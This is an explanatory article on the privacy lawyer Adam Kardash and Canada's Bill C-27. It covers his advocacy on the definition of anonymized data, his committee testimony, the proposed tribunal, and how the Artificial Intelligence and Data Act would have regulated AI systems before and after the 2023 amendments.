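# Adam Kardash on Bill C-27, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and AI compliance in Canada

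## Adam Kardash's work and the three parts of Bill C-27

Adam Kardash is a Canadian privacy lawyer and a partner in the Toronto office of the national business law firm Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt, where he co-chairs the privacy and data management practice. He took part in the public debate over Bill C-27, a 2022 federal bill that would have created a new privacy law for businesses, a related tribunal, and Canada's first general law on artificial intelligence. The bill died in January 2025, while a House of Commons committee was still reviewing it clause by clause. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which the bill would have largely replaced, stayed in force.

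### Career and clients

Kardash studied law at Osgoode Hall and joined the Ontario bar in 1994, according to his Osler profile, *Adam Kardash*. He is a past chair of the Ontario Bar Association's privacy section and taught a course on electronic commerce law to MBA students at York University for three years. In 2023 he told a parliamentary committee that he had practised exclusively in privacy for more than twenty years, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

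Kardash's clients are mostly organizations that hold personal information. Osler says they include Fortune 500 companies, as well as privacy officers and in-house lawyers in business, health care, government and the non-profit sector. He represents organizations when a regulator investigates them or a security breach exposes their data. He told the 2023 committee that he had "acted in" the well-known investigation into location data that the Public Health Agency of Canada obtained from the telephone company Telus during the pandemic, but he did not say for whom.

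He also heads AccessPrivacy, Osler's consulting and information service on privacy compliance. Privacy officers and in-house lawyers subscribe to its online tools and join its monthly calls. Chief privacy officers and senior counsel from many of Canada's larger companies take part in its forum.

Kardash also advises on online advertising. He is special counsel to the Interactive Advertising Bureau of Canada (IAB Canada), a trade association, and counsel to the Digital Advertising Alliance of Canada, a consortium of IAB Canada and seven other advertising and marketing associations. The alliance runs AdChoices, the industry's self-regulatory program for advertising based on people's online behaviour.

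On 30 May 2017, Kardash appeared with IAB Canada's president, Sonia Carreno, before the Commons ethics committee, which was then reviewing PIPEDA. Carreno told the members that the association represented more than 250 organizations and that "our members are data companies". Kardash argued that PIPEDA suited innovation well because its rules did not depend on any particular technology. He considered its most powerful feature to be accountability, under which an organization is responsible for personal information for as long as it holds it and has room to design its own way of complying.

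He then asked for four amendments, recorded in the official transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2017). Each would have let organizations do more without asking people for consent. He wanted an exception for legitimate business interests, a research exception that expressly covered data analytics, a broader exception for publicly available information, and clear permission to de-identify or anonymize data. He saw no compelling case for giving new enforcement powers to the Privacy Commissioner, the federal official who investigates complaints under PIPEDA. Instead, he asked that organizations have an express right to challenge how the Commissioner used the existing powers.

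This was advocacy for a client, but it was also a common position in industry at the time. Two insurance associations testified at the same sitting, and when a member asked whether any of the witnesses favoured letting the Commissioner issue binding orders, none did.

### The Canadian Anonymization Network

When Kardash testified on Bill C-27 six years later, he appeared for the Canadian Anonymization Network (CANON), which his own service, AccessPrivacy, had helped to found. CANON's other founders were Telus, the data de-identification company Privacy Analytics, and Symcor, which processes payments and statements for banks. Its other sponsors were the telephone companies Bell and Rogers, the bank TD and the credit bureau TransUnion. *Canadian Anonymization Network launched* (2019), by Kardash and Patricia Kosseim, gave CANON's primary purpose as promoting anonymization as a "privacy-respectful"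 way of using data in innovative and beneficial ways. CANON launched in the same week as the federal government's Digital Charter, a statement of principles that opened the way to new privacy legislation. Kardash and Kosseim pointed out that the government was about to consult on de-identification and on how much risk of re-identification the law should accept, and they presented CANON as a timely way to work on those questions.

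Bill C-27 would have kept de-identified data under privacy law, but not anonymized data. De-identified data has lost direct identifiers such as names, but someone may still be able to trace it to a person. Anonymized data no longer identifies anyone, by whatever standard the law sets. That standard therefore determines how much a bank or telephone company may do with customer records without having to obtain consent or meet the law's other requirements. Kardash's main argument to Parliament in 2023 was about where to set that standard.

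*Dismantling Data De-Identification*, a critical paper on the website of the federal telecommunications regulator, calls CANON an industry lobby group and also names the payment processor Moneris and the bank CIBC as members. It says the members want to turn data they already hold into new revenue, and cites Bell's plan to sell advertisers access to de-identified network and usage data. The paper quotes CANON's 2019 proposal to the federal industry department, under which information with no serious risk of re-identification could remain entirely outside PIPEDA, while low-risk information would stay under the act but might not need consent. The paper argues that every method of de-identification is fallible, so some of the unregulated data would be traceable.

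Federal officials took a more favourable view. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, told the committee studying Bill C-27 in April 2024 that CANON had members from the public, private and health sectors and drew on outside experts, including Statistics Canada, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada helped fund a CANON study, led by the anonymization researcher Khaled El Emam, of how member organizations produce non-identifiable data. The office's *Practices for generating non-identifiable data* states that the opinions in the study are those of its authors. The two accounts are compatible, because CANON has public-sector participants and technical expertise, and several of the companies that founded or sponsored it also had a financial interest in the legal definition it was trying to change.

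### PIPEDA and the pressure to replace it

PIPEDA, which Parliament adopted in 2000, governs how private organizations collect, use and disclose personal information (information about an identifiable individual) in the course of commercial activity. Its working rules are ten "fair information principles" from a Canadian Standards Association code, set out in a schedule to the act. They include accountability, consent, security and a person's access to their own information. An organization needs valid consent unless an exception applies, and it may handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have substantially similar laws, which apply there in place of PIPEDA except to federally regulated businesses.

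Enforcement is comparatively light. The Commissioner investigates complaints and reports findings and recommendations, but these do not bind the organization. The next step is an application to the Federal Court. The highest fine for an offence under the act is $100,000. Successive commissioners and the Commons ethics committee had called for stronger powers, as Charland, Savoie and van den Berg explain in *Bill C-27* (2022), the Library of Parliament's summary of the bill. Trade with Europe was another consideration. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. It had recognized PIPEDA as adequate in 2001, under an older directive, and was due to reassess it against the stricter General Data Protection Regulation.

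The government's first replacement bill, Bill C-11, was introduced in November 2020 and died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. Bill C-27 reused most of it, with amendments, and added the AI act.

### What the three acts would have done

The first and longest act was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA). It would have rewritten PIPEDA's principles as ordinary statutory provisions. Consent would have remained the general rule, with added exceptions for certain business activities and for disclosures with a socially beneficial purpose. Individuals would have gained the right to have their information erased and to move it between organizations in an approved data-sharing framework.

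Two exceptions in the CPPA closely resembled requests Kardash had made for the advertisers in 2017. One was for an organization's legitimate interests, and the other was for the internal use of de-identified information in research, analysis and development. The CPPA did not follow his argument on enforcement, since it would have given the Commissioner the power to issue binding orders.

This privacy act also covered AI through its rules on automated decision systems, meaning technology that makes a decision about a person, or assists or replaces the human who makes it. If such a system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect someone, that person could have asked for an explanation. The organization would have had to say what type of personal information the system used, where that information came from, and the main factors behind the result. Charland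 and colleagues note that the CPPA gave the person no explicit right to ask an employee to reverse the decision.

The second act would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, with three to six members, at least three of them experienced in information and privacy law. The tribunal would have heard appeals from the Commissioner's decisions and decided whether to impose penalties. The Commissioner could have ordered a company to stop a practice but could only have recommended a penalty. Only a court on judicial review could have overturned the tribunal's rulings. One of the main disputes over the bill was whether the tribunal would protect fair procedure or merely slow enforcement.

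The third act was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would have applied to the private sector, with its main duties falling on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, which the bill as tabled left to regulations to define. A minister would have enforced the act and could have delegated most powers to a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner inside the government. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, and required the company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

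The bill provided for several kinds of penalties, and the table gives the maximums for organizations in Canadian dollars. For fines that a court could have imposed under the new acts, it uses the higher maximum, for conviction on indictment. Percentages are of gross global revenue in the previous financial year, and the maximum was the dollar amount or the percentage, whichever was larger.

| Act | Conduct | Who imposes the penalty | Ceiling |
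|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (in force) | Offences under the act | Court | $100,000 |
| CPPA | Breach of listed privacy duties | Tribunal | $10 million or 3% |
| CPPA | Certain serious breaches, defying the Commissioner's orders, obstruction | Court | $25 million or 5% |
| AIDA | Breach of the duties on AI systems and anonymized data, or obstruction | Court | $10 million or 3% |
| AIDA | Knowingly using unlawfully obtained personal information for AI; releasing a system that causes serious harm, knowingly or recklessly, or with intent to defraud | Court | $25 million or 5% |

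A company with global revenue of $10 billion would have faced a tribunal penalty of up to $300 million or a court fine of up to $500 million. Serious breaches under the CPPA included using de-identified data to identify someone outside the permitted cases, so CANON's members had a direct interest in the penalties as well as the definitions. AIDA would also have let courts imprison individuals for up to five years less a day for the offences in the last row. It allowed for administrative penalties but left their amounts to regulations. The CPPA would have let people sue for damages once the Commissioner or the tribunal had found a breach, or a court had fined the organization for one.

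### From tabling to prorogation

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled the bill on 16 June 2022. The House approved it at second reading on 24 April 2023 in two separate votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the INDU committee). The official record, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), lists 34 committee meetings on the bill, from 26 September 2023 to 26 September 2024.

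Champagne announced amendments in the autumn of 2023, as the hearings were beginning. His privacy proposals would recognize privacy as a fundamental right in the CPPA's preamble and purpose clause, and strengthen protections for children. Witnesses were therefore commenting on a text the government had already said it would change.

Clause-by-clause study, in which a committee votes on a bill's provisions and on amendments to them, began in April 2024. The law firm Gowling WLG (2025) describes an impasse over the tribunal, which opposition parties thought would delay enforcement and weaken the Commissioner. Members also discussed separating the AI act so that the privacy reform could go ahead alone, but reached no agreement. Bill C-27 had not returned to the full House when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, ending the session and the unfinished bills in it. DLA Piper (2026) counts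 a later bill, C-36, as the third attempt to modernize PIPEDA in six years.

Kardash testified for CANON by video link on 24 October 2023, alongside El Emam. The meeting covered the whole bill, and two of the other witnesses discussed AIDA in their opening statements. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer at McInnes Cooper, wanted it made into a separate bill. Daniel Therrien, a former Privacy Commissioner, thought its skeletal text was defensible because the technology was changing so quickly, provided that the act itself recognized fundamental rights. The full transcript in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *INDU Committee Meeting* (2023) shows that Kardash did not discuss AIDA in his opening statement or his answers. He spoke about the privacy part of the bill, chiefly the definition of anonymized data. When members asked, he also discussed the tribunal, children's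 data and the absence of privacy rules for political parties. He took part in the debate over AIDA elsewhere, at professional events and in publications, where some of the views on record belong to his guests or colleagues.

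## His testimony on anonymized data, penalties and political parties

At the October 2023 meeting, Kardash presented CANON's brief on the CPPA and took questions. Most of his answers defended the brief, but he said he was giving his personal views when he supported the tribunal and regretted that the bill left out political parties. He said CANON's most important recommendation concerned the definition of "anonymize" as applied to personal information.

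### The definition CANON wanted to change

PIPEDA defines neither "anonymize" nor "de-identify". Fasken's *Anonymization and De-identification under Bill C-27* (2022) explains that organizations have had to work out for themselves how to alter data so that it stops being personal information. The CPPA would have defined both. Its definition of "de-identify" included the statement that "a risk of the individual being identified remains", in the text that the Conservative member Bernard Généreux read to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The definition of "anonymize" was much stricter. An organization would have had to modify the information "irreversibly and permanently", in line with "generally accepted best practices", so that nobody could identify an individual from it, directly or indirectly, "by any means".

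Kardash said the bill's definition of anonymized data set "an extremely high and practically unworkable threshold", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 091* (2023). He objected that the definition took no account of how likely identification was. Read literally, it would have excluded data that someone could trace to a person only with extraordinary effort.

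El Emam explained why he thought no organization could meet such a standard. Anonymization makes the risk of identification very small, he said, but cannot eliminate it. It combines changes to the data with controls on the people who use it. Replica Analytics' *Exploring the Concept of Identifiability in Canada's Proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2022), slides from an event at which Kardash also spoke, gives examples of each. An organization can make details less exact, remove some, add random noise or generate synthetic data. It can also impose security, privacy and contractual controls.

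CANON proposed keeping the reference to best practices and adding the concept of "reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances". Data would then count as anonymized if there was no reasonably foreseeable risk, in its actual setting, that someone could identify a person from it. Kardash argued that this matched how Canadian courts already decided whether information was identifiable. He said CANON's brief cited at least 12 statutes with the same or similar wording, including Quebec's Law 25 and Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act. He expected a different federal standard to cause confusion and "reticence risk", his term for organizations avoiding the use of data at all.

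Other lawyers shared his concern. Éloïse Gratton, a partner at Borden Ladner Gervais who advises large companies, told the same meeting that the definition was stricter than European or Quebec law and might be impossible to meet. Sookman (2022), in *CPPA problems and criticisms*, also contrasted it with the European test of whether identification is "reasonably likely". A section of the Canadian Bar Association argued in *Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* that the threshold would have overturned Federal Court case law without a stated reason.

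Kardash told members that everyone CANON consulted had accepted its proposal. CANON had set up a working group in August 2022 and held a workshop with more than 100 participants. This shows wide support among the people CANON consulted, but it is weaker evidence of what others thought.

His comparison with Quebec also left out part of the Quebec provision. The provision, which the New Democrat Brian Masse read aloud in April 2024, refers to what is reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances, but it also includes the word "irreversibly" and requires organizations to follow criteria set by regulation, as openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology* shows. The change Kardash described to the committee would have added the foreseeability test without those criteria.

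### An illustration with a group of 11

Suppose a hospital removes the names from a file of patient records but keeps each patient's year of birth, sex and region. These are indirect identifiers, which do not name anyone but can help narrow down whose record it is. Suppose also that the smallest group of patients who share all three has 11 members. Someone who knows that a neighbour is in the file, and knows only those three facts about them, has at most a 1 in 11 chance (about 0.09) of picking out the neighbour's record.

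The file meets the CPPA's definition of de-identified data, because the names are gone and some risk remains. It would not meet the definition of anonymized data as tabled, at least on a literal reading, because a chance of 0.09 is not zero. Enlarging the smallest group to 100 people would reduce the chance to 0.01, but the file still would not meet that definition.

Under CANON's version, the answer would depend on where the data went. If the hospital posted the file online, it could reasonably foresee that someone would try to find a neighbour in it. If it gave the file to one research team, on a secure server and under a contract that banned re-identification, an attempt would be less likely. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 10, the chance that someone tries and succeeds is at most 1/10 × 1/11, or about 0.009.

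Even then, a regulator would have to decide whether 0.009 was low enough, because CANON's test set no numerical threshold. El Emam said that organizations such as Health Canada had defined a "very small" risk precisely, but he gave the committee no figure, so his testimony does not establish whether 0.09 would have passed.

### The Telus investigation

The Conservative member Ryan Williams asked whether the bill, with CANON's amendments, would "fix that situation", referring to the Telus location data case. He recalled that Therrien had doubted that most Telus users knew how the company would use their data.

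Kardash, who had acted in the investigation, praised the Privacy Commissioner's work on it. He said the Commissioner had found that the data the Public Health Agency received was not identifiable in the context of the disclosures. It was therefore not personal information, and the consent rules did not apply. He attributed this result to sophisticated methods of altering the data, combined with administrative, security and physical controls. He added that CANON's amendment would make no difference to such a case because it reflected existing law.

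Therrien largely agreed. He said that when the matter first came before him as commissioner, his office had not yet seen the companies' measures. In his view, truly anonymized information was no longer at risk and could be shared more freely.

However, on Kardash's own reading of the bill as tabled, the act might still have applied to the Telus data, because contextual controls cannot rule out identification "by any means".

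Kardash also assured Williams that de-identified data would be subject to "all the protections within the statute". This assurance was too broad. Aird & Berlis' *Anonymization and De-identification* notes that the CPPA's requirements on access, correction and disposal would not have applied to de-identified data.

### The committee rewrites the definition

A submission from the office of the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, which Williams quoted in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 117* (2024), objected instead to the phrase "generally accepted best practices". The bill did not define those practices, and the office feared that organizations might rely on techniques "promoted by certain experts or groups" that did not protect a particular dataset well enough. On 10 April 2024 Masse moved an amendment, NDP-2, to delete the phrase.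 The amendment also had no foreseeability test, so it would have made the definition stricter.

The government's own amendment, G-2, kept best practices and added "reasonably foreseeable" risk, both of which CANON wanted. G-2 changed the same lines as NDP-2, so the committee could not consider G-2 if it adopted NDP-2.

Members debated the choice at length on 15 April. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked who would decide what level of risk was acceptable, since no technique could rule out re-identification. According to openparliament.ca, he called CANON "a lobby group" and "a collection of companies", and said he was not convinced that industry would be prevented from setting its own standards. He also rejected the government's claim that the bill matched Quebec law, because Quebec sets criteria by regulation. The Conservative Rick Perkins also did not want Canadian privacy law guided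 by an organization he considered dominated by banks, telephone companies and insurers.

Williams gave the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology an example of the danger. In 2006 Netflix released film ratings by supposedly anonymous users for a public competition. Researchers then identified some of them by comparing the ratings with public reviews on the film website IMDb. In the hospital illustration, similar outside information could reduce a group of 11 to one person.

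Mark Schaan, the senior industry department official, defended both parts of G-2. He argued that a duty to follow best practices would make companies keep up with new techniques, while the Commissioner would still judge whether they had complied. He said "reasonably foreseeable" was a well-established legal concept that appeared almost 50 times in PIPEDA. Without it, he argued, companies might avoid anonymizing data and work with more identifiable information, which would be worse for privacy.

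The foreseeability test was more lenient than the bill as tabled, which required a company to ensure that nobody could be identified. The Liberal member Ryan Turnbull suggested that the test would raise the standard, and Schaan agreed. A company could no longer defend itself by saying it had believed its data was anonymous, but the tabled bill did not allow that defence either. Kardash had been more direct in October, when he told members that the bar was "too high".

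Garon's criticism applied more strongly to best practices than to foreseeable risk. Schaan acknowledged that industry takes part in the bodies that write technical standards, alongside academics and civil society. The Commissioner and the courts would have decided whether a risk was reasonably foreseeable, which is a legal question.

Turnbull first offered to keep best practices but have the government define them by regulation, as in Quebec. After a short suspension, the parties agreed on a different compromise that dropped best practices and kept the foreseeability test. Masse accepted the wording on 17 April after confirming that the Privacy Commissioner could work with it, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #119 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The committee agreed to Turnbull's change and then to NDP-2 as amended, so G-2 was no longer needed. The House of Commons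 Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) give no vote count for either decision.

The table compares the versions.

| Version of the definition | Best practices | Foreseeability test | Criteria set by regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-27 as tabled | Yes | No | No |
| CANON's proposal and G-2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quebec's Law 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NDP-2 as first moved | No | No | No |
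| Turnbull's offer of 15 April | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text adopted on 17 April | No | Yes | No |

CANON therefore won the change that Kardash had called its most important, but lost the reference to best practices, which El Emam had described as important and necessary. The words "irreversibly and permanently" appear to have stayed, because the amendment replaced only the two lines after them. A court would have had to reconcile that wording with a test based on foreseeable risk, but the bill died before the definition became law.

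### Penalties and the tribunal

When Masse asked each witness about the proposed tribunal, Kardash said he was "fully in favour" because penalties could reach hundreds of millions of dollars for larger corporations. He argued that with penalties this large, companies needed stronger procedural fairness, and that a tribunal would help to provide it and to set an appropriate penalty in each case.

Therrien thought the tribunal would cause delay and duplicate the Commissioner's expert work. He knew of no other jurisdiction with such a body in its privacy law. Elsewhere, including in Quebec, the data protection authority itself makes orders and imposes fines, even very large ones. If the federal Commissioner investigated a company jointly with those authorities, their decisions could take effect while his waited for the tribunal. Therrien accepted that an office that both investigates and judges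 might face a conflict, but said that many administrative tribunals manage this by keeping the two functions separate, and that courts can review their decisions.

Fraser agreed with Kardash that someone independent of the Commissioner should decide on penalties. He pointed to Canadian models such as competition law, which has a separate commissioner and tribunal. But he saw no reason why the Federal Court could not do the job, and he worried that setting up a tribunal would take years. Gratton feared that it would add risk for businesses and harm the Commissioner's informal dialogue with them.

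Kardash's argument supports having an independent body decide large penalties, but it does not show that a new tribunal would be better than the Federal Court. He did not address Therrien's point about joint investigations.

### Disclosures without consent

The CPPA would have let organizations disclose de-identified information without people's knowledge or consent for "socially beneficial purposes", such as health, public infrastructure or environmental protection. The recipients could be government bodies, health care institutions, universities, public libraries or others named in regulations. The Bloc member Sébastien Lemire was concerned that some recipients would not be subject to the act.

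Kardash supported these disclosures, which he called "data for good", but wanted stricter safeguards than the government had proposed. CANON proposed that the disclosing organization notify the Privacy Commissioner, sign an agreement binding the recipient and meet any further requirements set by regulation. The agreement would have partly answered Lemire's concern, since a recipient not covered by the act would still have had contractual obligations.

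Others wanted broader changes. In a brief to the committee, Kate Robertson cited a 2022 report from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, on the use of de-identified location data under this exception and the one for legitimate interests. The report proposed 19 amendments to the CPPA.

### Children and political parties

The Conservative Brad Vis asked whether the bill should define a child. Kardash did not think so. He said the bill already treated minors' information as sensitive, which would affect how other provisions applied, including the duty to protect data with suitable safeguards. He added that children under 13 would not have the capacity to consent.

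The bill set no such age. Fraser wanted it to presume that children under 13 could not make their own privacy decisions. She also wanted it to define a minor as anyone aged 18 or younger, because the age of majority varies between provinces. Therrien wanted the act to refer to "the best interest of the child". Vis later moved an amendment defining a minor as a person under 18, but the meeting of 17 April 2024 ended before members voted on it.

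Kardash and Therrien agreed that privacy law should cover political parties. Kardash saw "no public policy rationale" for leaving out their use of personal information, and thought Bill C-27 could have covered it, although a separate law was also possible. He said federal parties had to post a privacy statement but had no duty to report security breaches, obtain consent or give people access to their information, and that no independent ombudsman handled complaints. When the chair, Joël Lightbound, asked where to start, Kardash chose complaints to the Privacy Commissioner, breach notification and access rights. Therrien suggested rules on use, disclosure and security, and noted that privacy laws in Europe, British Columbia and Quebec already applied to parties.

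### Accountability

When asked whether the bill could cope with changing technology, Kardash praised it for being neutral between technologies and sectors. He said the Canadian system was fundamentally based on accountability, though people often called it consent-based, and he believed Canada had led the world in this approach. He had made much the same case for PIPEDA in 2017.

Therrien also wanted principles that would last as technology changed, but he thought PIPEDA had lacked the rules needed to ensure protection. He doubted that complaints would reveal enough violations, because people rarely know how companies use their data. He therefore wanted the Commissioner to be able to audit a company without first suspecting it of breaking the law.

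## How AIDA would have worked and what Kardash contributed to the debate

AIDA, the AI part of Bill C-27, would have placed duties on the companies that build, sell and run AI systems. It created no new rights for individuals, and it left most of the detail to regulations that the government had not yet written. The debate covered both the act as tabled in June 2022 and the version with the amendments that Champagne sent to the INDU committee on 28 November 2023. Kardash led discussions of both versions for AccessPrivacy, but he published almost nothing about what he thought of the design.

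### The act as tabled

AIDA would have applied to anyone who designed, developed or supplied an AI system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It would also have applied to anyone who processed or supplied data about human activities for such a system. The definition of an AI system covered neural networks, machine learning "or another technique". *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a guide from Gratton's law firm, BLG, warns that this wording could include many programs that few people would call AI.

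*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the whole act with the proposed amendments. Both the original and amended versions excluded federal government institutions, and products and services controlled by the defence minister or the federal intelligence agencies.

A company responsible for an AI system would have had these duties under the tabled version:

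1. Assess whether the system was high-impact, using criteria in the regulations, and record the reasons.
2. If it was, establish measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output.
3. Monitor whether people followed those measures and whether the measures worked.
4. Keep records of the measures.
5. Publish a plain-language description of the system. A supplier would have explained the intended use, and an operator the actual use.
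6. Notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

Harm meant physical or psychological harm to a person, damage to their property, or economic loss. Output was biased if it treated someone adversely, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. Regulations could have defined what counted as a justification and which harm was "material". A company therefore might not have been able to tell from the act alone whether its system was high-impact.

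AIDA would also have required anyone who used or supplied anonymized data for any AI system to establish measures for how they anonymized the data and managed it afterwards. It would therefore have regulated some uses of anonymized data that the CPPA left out. BLG thought the duty might require companies to guard against attacks that recover personal information from a trained model.

The minister could have ordered a company to act on an audit's results and filed the order in the Federal Court, which would have enforced it as its own. Breaching any of the duties would also have been an offence. The maximum fine for an organization would have been $5 million or 2% of global revenue, whichever was larger, on summary conviction, the simpler criminal procedure, and $10 million or 3%, whichever was larger, on indictment. A company would have had a defence if it proved it had exercised due diligence.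 The government could not have pursued the same conduct both as an offence and through an administrative penalty.

### The 2023 amendments

In the letter that accompanied the amendments, ISED (2023), Champagne wrote that the most consistent request had been for more clarity. ISED is the federal industry department. The amendments put seven classes of high-impact use into a schedule to the act:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
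- decisions about whether to provide a service to a person, its type or cost, and who receives it first
- biometric identification, except to confirm a person's identity with their consent, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except for certain medical uses already under the Food and Drugs Act
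- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- assistance to police in law enforcement

A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a listed class. The cabinet could have changed the list by regulation, after considering the severity of possible harm, human rights and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

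The amendments also replaced the broad category of "person responsible" with separate duties for each role. A company supplying a machine learning model for use in a high-impact system would have had to establish measures for the model's training data, address the risk of biased output and prepare a "model card", a document describing the model. Regulations would have set the card's contents.

AIDA would have set separate rules for general-purpose systems, which are designed for many fields and purposes. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight and have a third party assess its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify the output as AI-generated. Operators of any AI system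 that a person could mistake for a human, general-purpose or not, would have had to tell people they were communicating with AI, with a limited exception for some consumer products.

ISED explained that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance only once they put a system on the market or into use, not during research and development. The duty on anonymized data was removed, although the new rules on training data could have addressed some of the same issues.

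The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner would have gained powers to investigate and conduct audits, while the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix or withdraw a system. The amendments appear to have left a gap in the obstruction offence, because they deleted the definition of "regulated activity" but the offence still applied to a person carrying one out.

### A loan approval tool under both versions

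Suppose a software developer in Ontario sells a lender in British Columbia a tool that scores loan applications. The tool approves 60% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 40% from another, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts. If most people in the second neighbourhood belong to one ethnic group, the result could be biased output even if the tool never records anyone's ethnicity.

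Under the tabled act, both companies would have had to assess whether the tool was high-impact, but they would have needed the regulations to do so. Under the amendments, it would very probably have been high-impact, because it helps decide whether a person receives a service and perhaps at what cost. One reason ISED gave for including this class was "red-lining", the practice of denying services to people because of where they live.

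| Question | AIDA as tabled | AIDA with the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Was the tool high-impact? | Depended on future regulations | Very probably, as a decision about services |
| What would the developer have done? | Reduce risks, monitor the measures, keep records, publish the intended use and report material harm | Before release, assess likely effects, reduce risks and test the safeguards, check reliability, include human oversight features and write a manual for the lender |
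| What would the lender have done? | The same, but publish the actual use | Reduce risks and test its own safeguards, have people oversee the tool, collect user feedback, publish a description and respond to serious harm |
| What did the act leave to regulations? | The criteria for high impact, the content of the measures and the meaning of material harm | How to carry out most of these steps, any additional measures and the deadline for existing tools |

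The amendments would also have required both companies to have a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training, data and risk management. If the lender had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had not met its duties, the lender would have had to make sure they were met. If a company later changed the tool so that it posed different risks, the act would have treated the result as a new system. ISED intended the party in control of the change to be responsible for it.

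If the tool wrongly refused many applicants, the tabled act might have required either company to notify the minister, because its definition of harm included economic loss. The amended act would have required the lender to suspend the tool and report to the Commissioner, but only if the tool had caused "serious harm" or its safeguards against such harm were failing. This duty was stronger, but the amendments did not define serious harm and ISED's examples were death and bodily harm, so it might not have applied to unfair loan refusals at all.

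The maximum fines did not change. A lender with $1 billion in global revenue that breached these duties could have been fined up to $30 million on indictment or $20 million on summary conviction.

### Kardash's calls on AIDA

In *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, Kardash introduced a December 2022 AccessPrivacy call on the tabled act. He led the call with a panel of experts, including Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law and policy at the University of Ottawa.

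Kardash led a one-hour call on the amendments on 20 December 2023. Osler's *Monthly Privacy Call* (2023) lists the other participants as Scassa and two partners in Osler's technology group, Michael Fekete and Sam Ip. The call's stated aim was to clarify the amendments' main features and implications.

*Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments* (Fekete, Ip and Kardash, 2023) summarizes the call. The group discussed the difficulty of regulating AI, the breadth of "high-impact" and its classes, and the proposed enforcement system. They also compared the requirements for high-impact systems, general-purpose systems and machine learning models with those in other jurisdictions. The experts ended by saying what they would recommend to the INDU committee if invited to speak. The summary does not give those recommendations, quote Kardash's questions or attribute an answer to any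 speaker.

It does contain one judgement on AIDA's design. The three lawyers wrote that the original act left so much to regulations that it was "difficult to assess its efficacy". They called the amendments a "wholesale change" to the original framework, but did not say whether the amendments had solved the problem. Kardash shares responsibility for that criticism as a co-author, but there is no known signed article, press quotation or quoted remark from a recording in which he alone judges AIDA's design.

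### The dispute over the design

Committee members had a similar concern about regulations. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, complained in October 2023 that AIDA set out no public policy framework and amounted to "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation."

Therrien answered part of this criticism at the same meeting. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), he defended the skeletal text on condition that it recognize fundamental rights, and said that regulating AI too precisely too soon would be a mistake. He also considered proactive audits particularly important for AI and did not think self-regulation was enough.

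The amendments only partly met his conditions. The cabinet would have had to consider international human rights when it changed the list of high-impact uses, but the act's purpose clause still did not mention fundamental rights. The Commissioner could have demanded a company's accountability framework without suspecting a breach, but an audit would still have required reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules or was likely to.

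Sookman (2023) argued in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that the amended act still left all the key obligations to regulations, without principles to guide the people writing them. The loan example supports much of this criticism. The amendments specified what kinds of steps the developer and the lender would have to take, but regulations would still have determined how thorough those steps had to be.

Fraser wanted Parliament to put AIDA in a separate bill and to exempt research and development, which he thought posed no real risk to individuals until a system reached the public. The amendments a month later largely exempted it, although companies would still have had to keep records of the data and processes they used in development.

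Fraser's constitutional objection was harder to resolve. Perkins asked him about a challenge under the Charter of Rights, but he answered about the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces. He said Parliament had little authority over a university researcher in Toronto, or a small company in Nova Scotia that adopted an AI system for its own use. BLG thought this would matter less in practice. It reasoned that few systems would stay within a single province, so the government probably meant AIDA to cover nearly all AI in Canada.

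AIDA was limited to international and interprovincial trade. A tool sold by an Ontario developer to a lender in British Columbia easily fits that wording, but one that a credit union built for its own members in one province might have fallen outside it. The amendments kept this limit, so they did not remove the gap.

Fraser also thought it dangerous to exclude the government, which decides on benefits and immigration and "has guns". *Planned Obsolescence*, by the University of Ottawa technology law clinic CIPPIC, also called for AIDA to cover public-sector AI. ISED replied that the Charter and a federal directive on automated decisions already bound federal institutions, and that AIDA would still apply to systems that private companies sold to police, courts or health authorities. AIDA would therefore have regulated a company that supplied a police tool, but not a federal agency that built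 its own.

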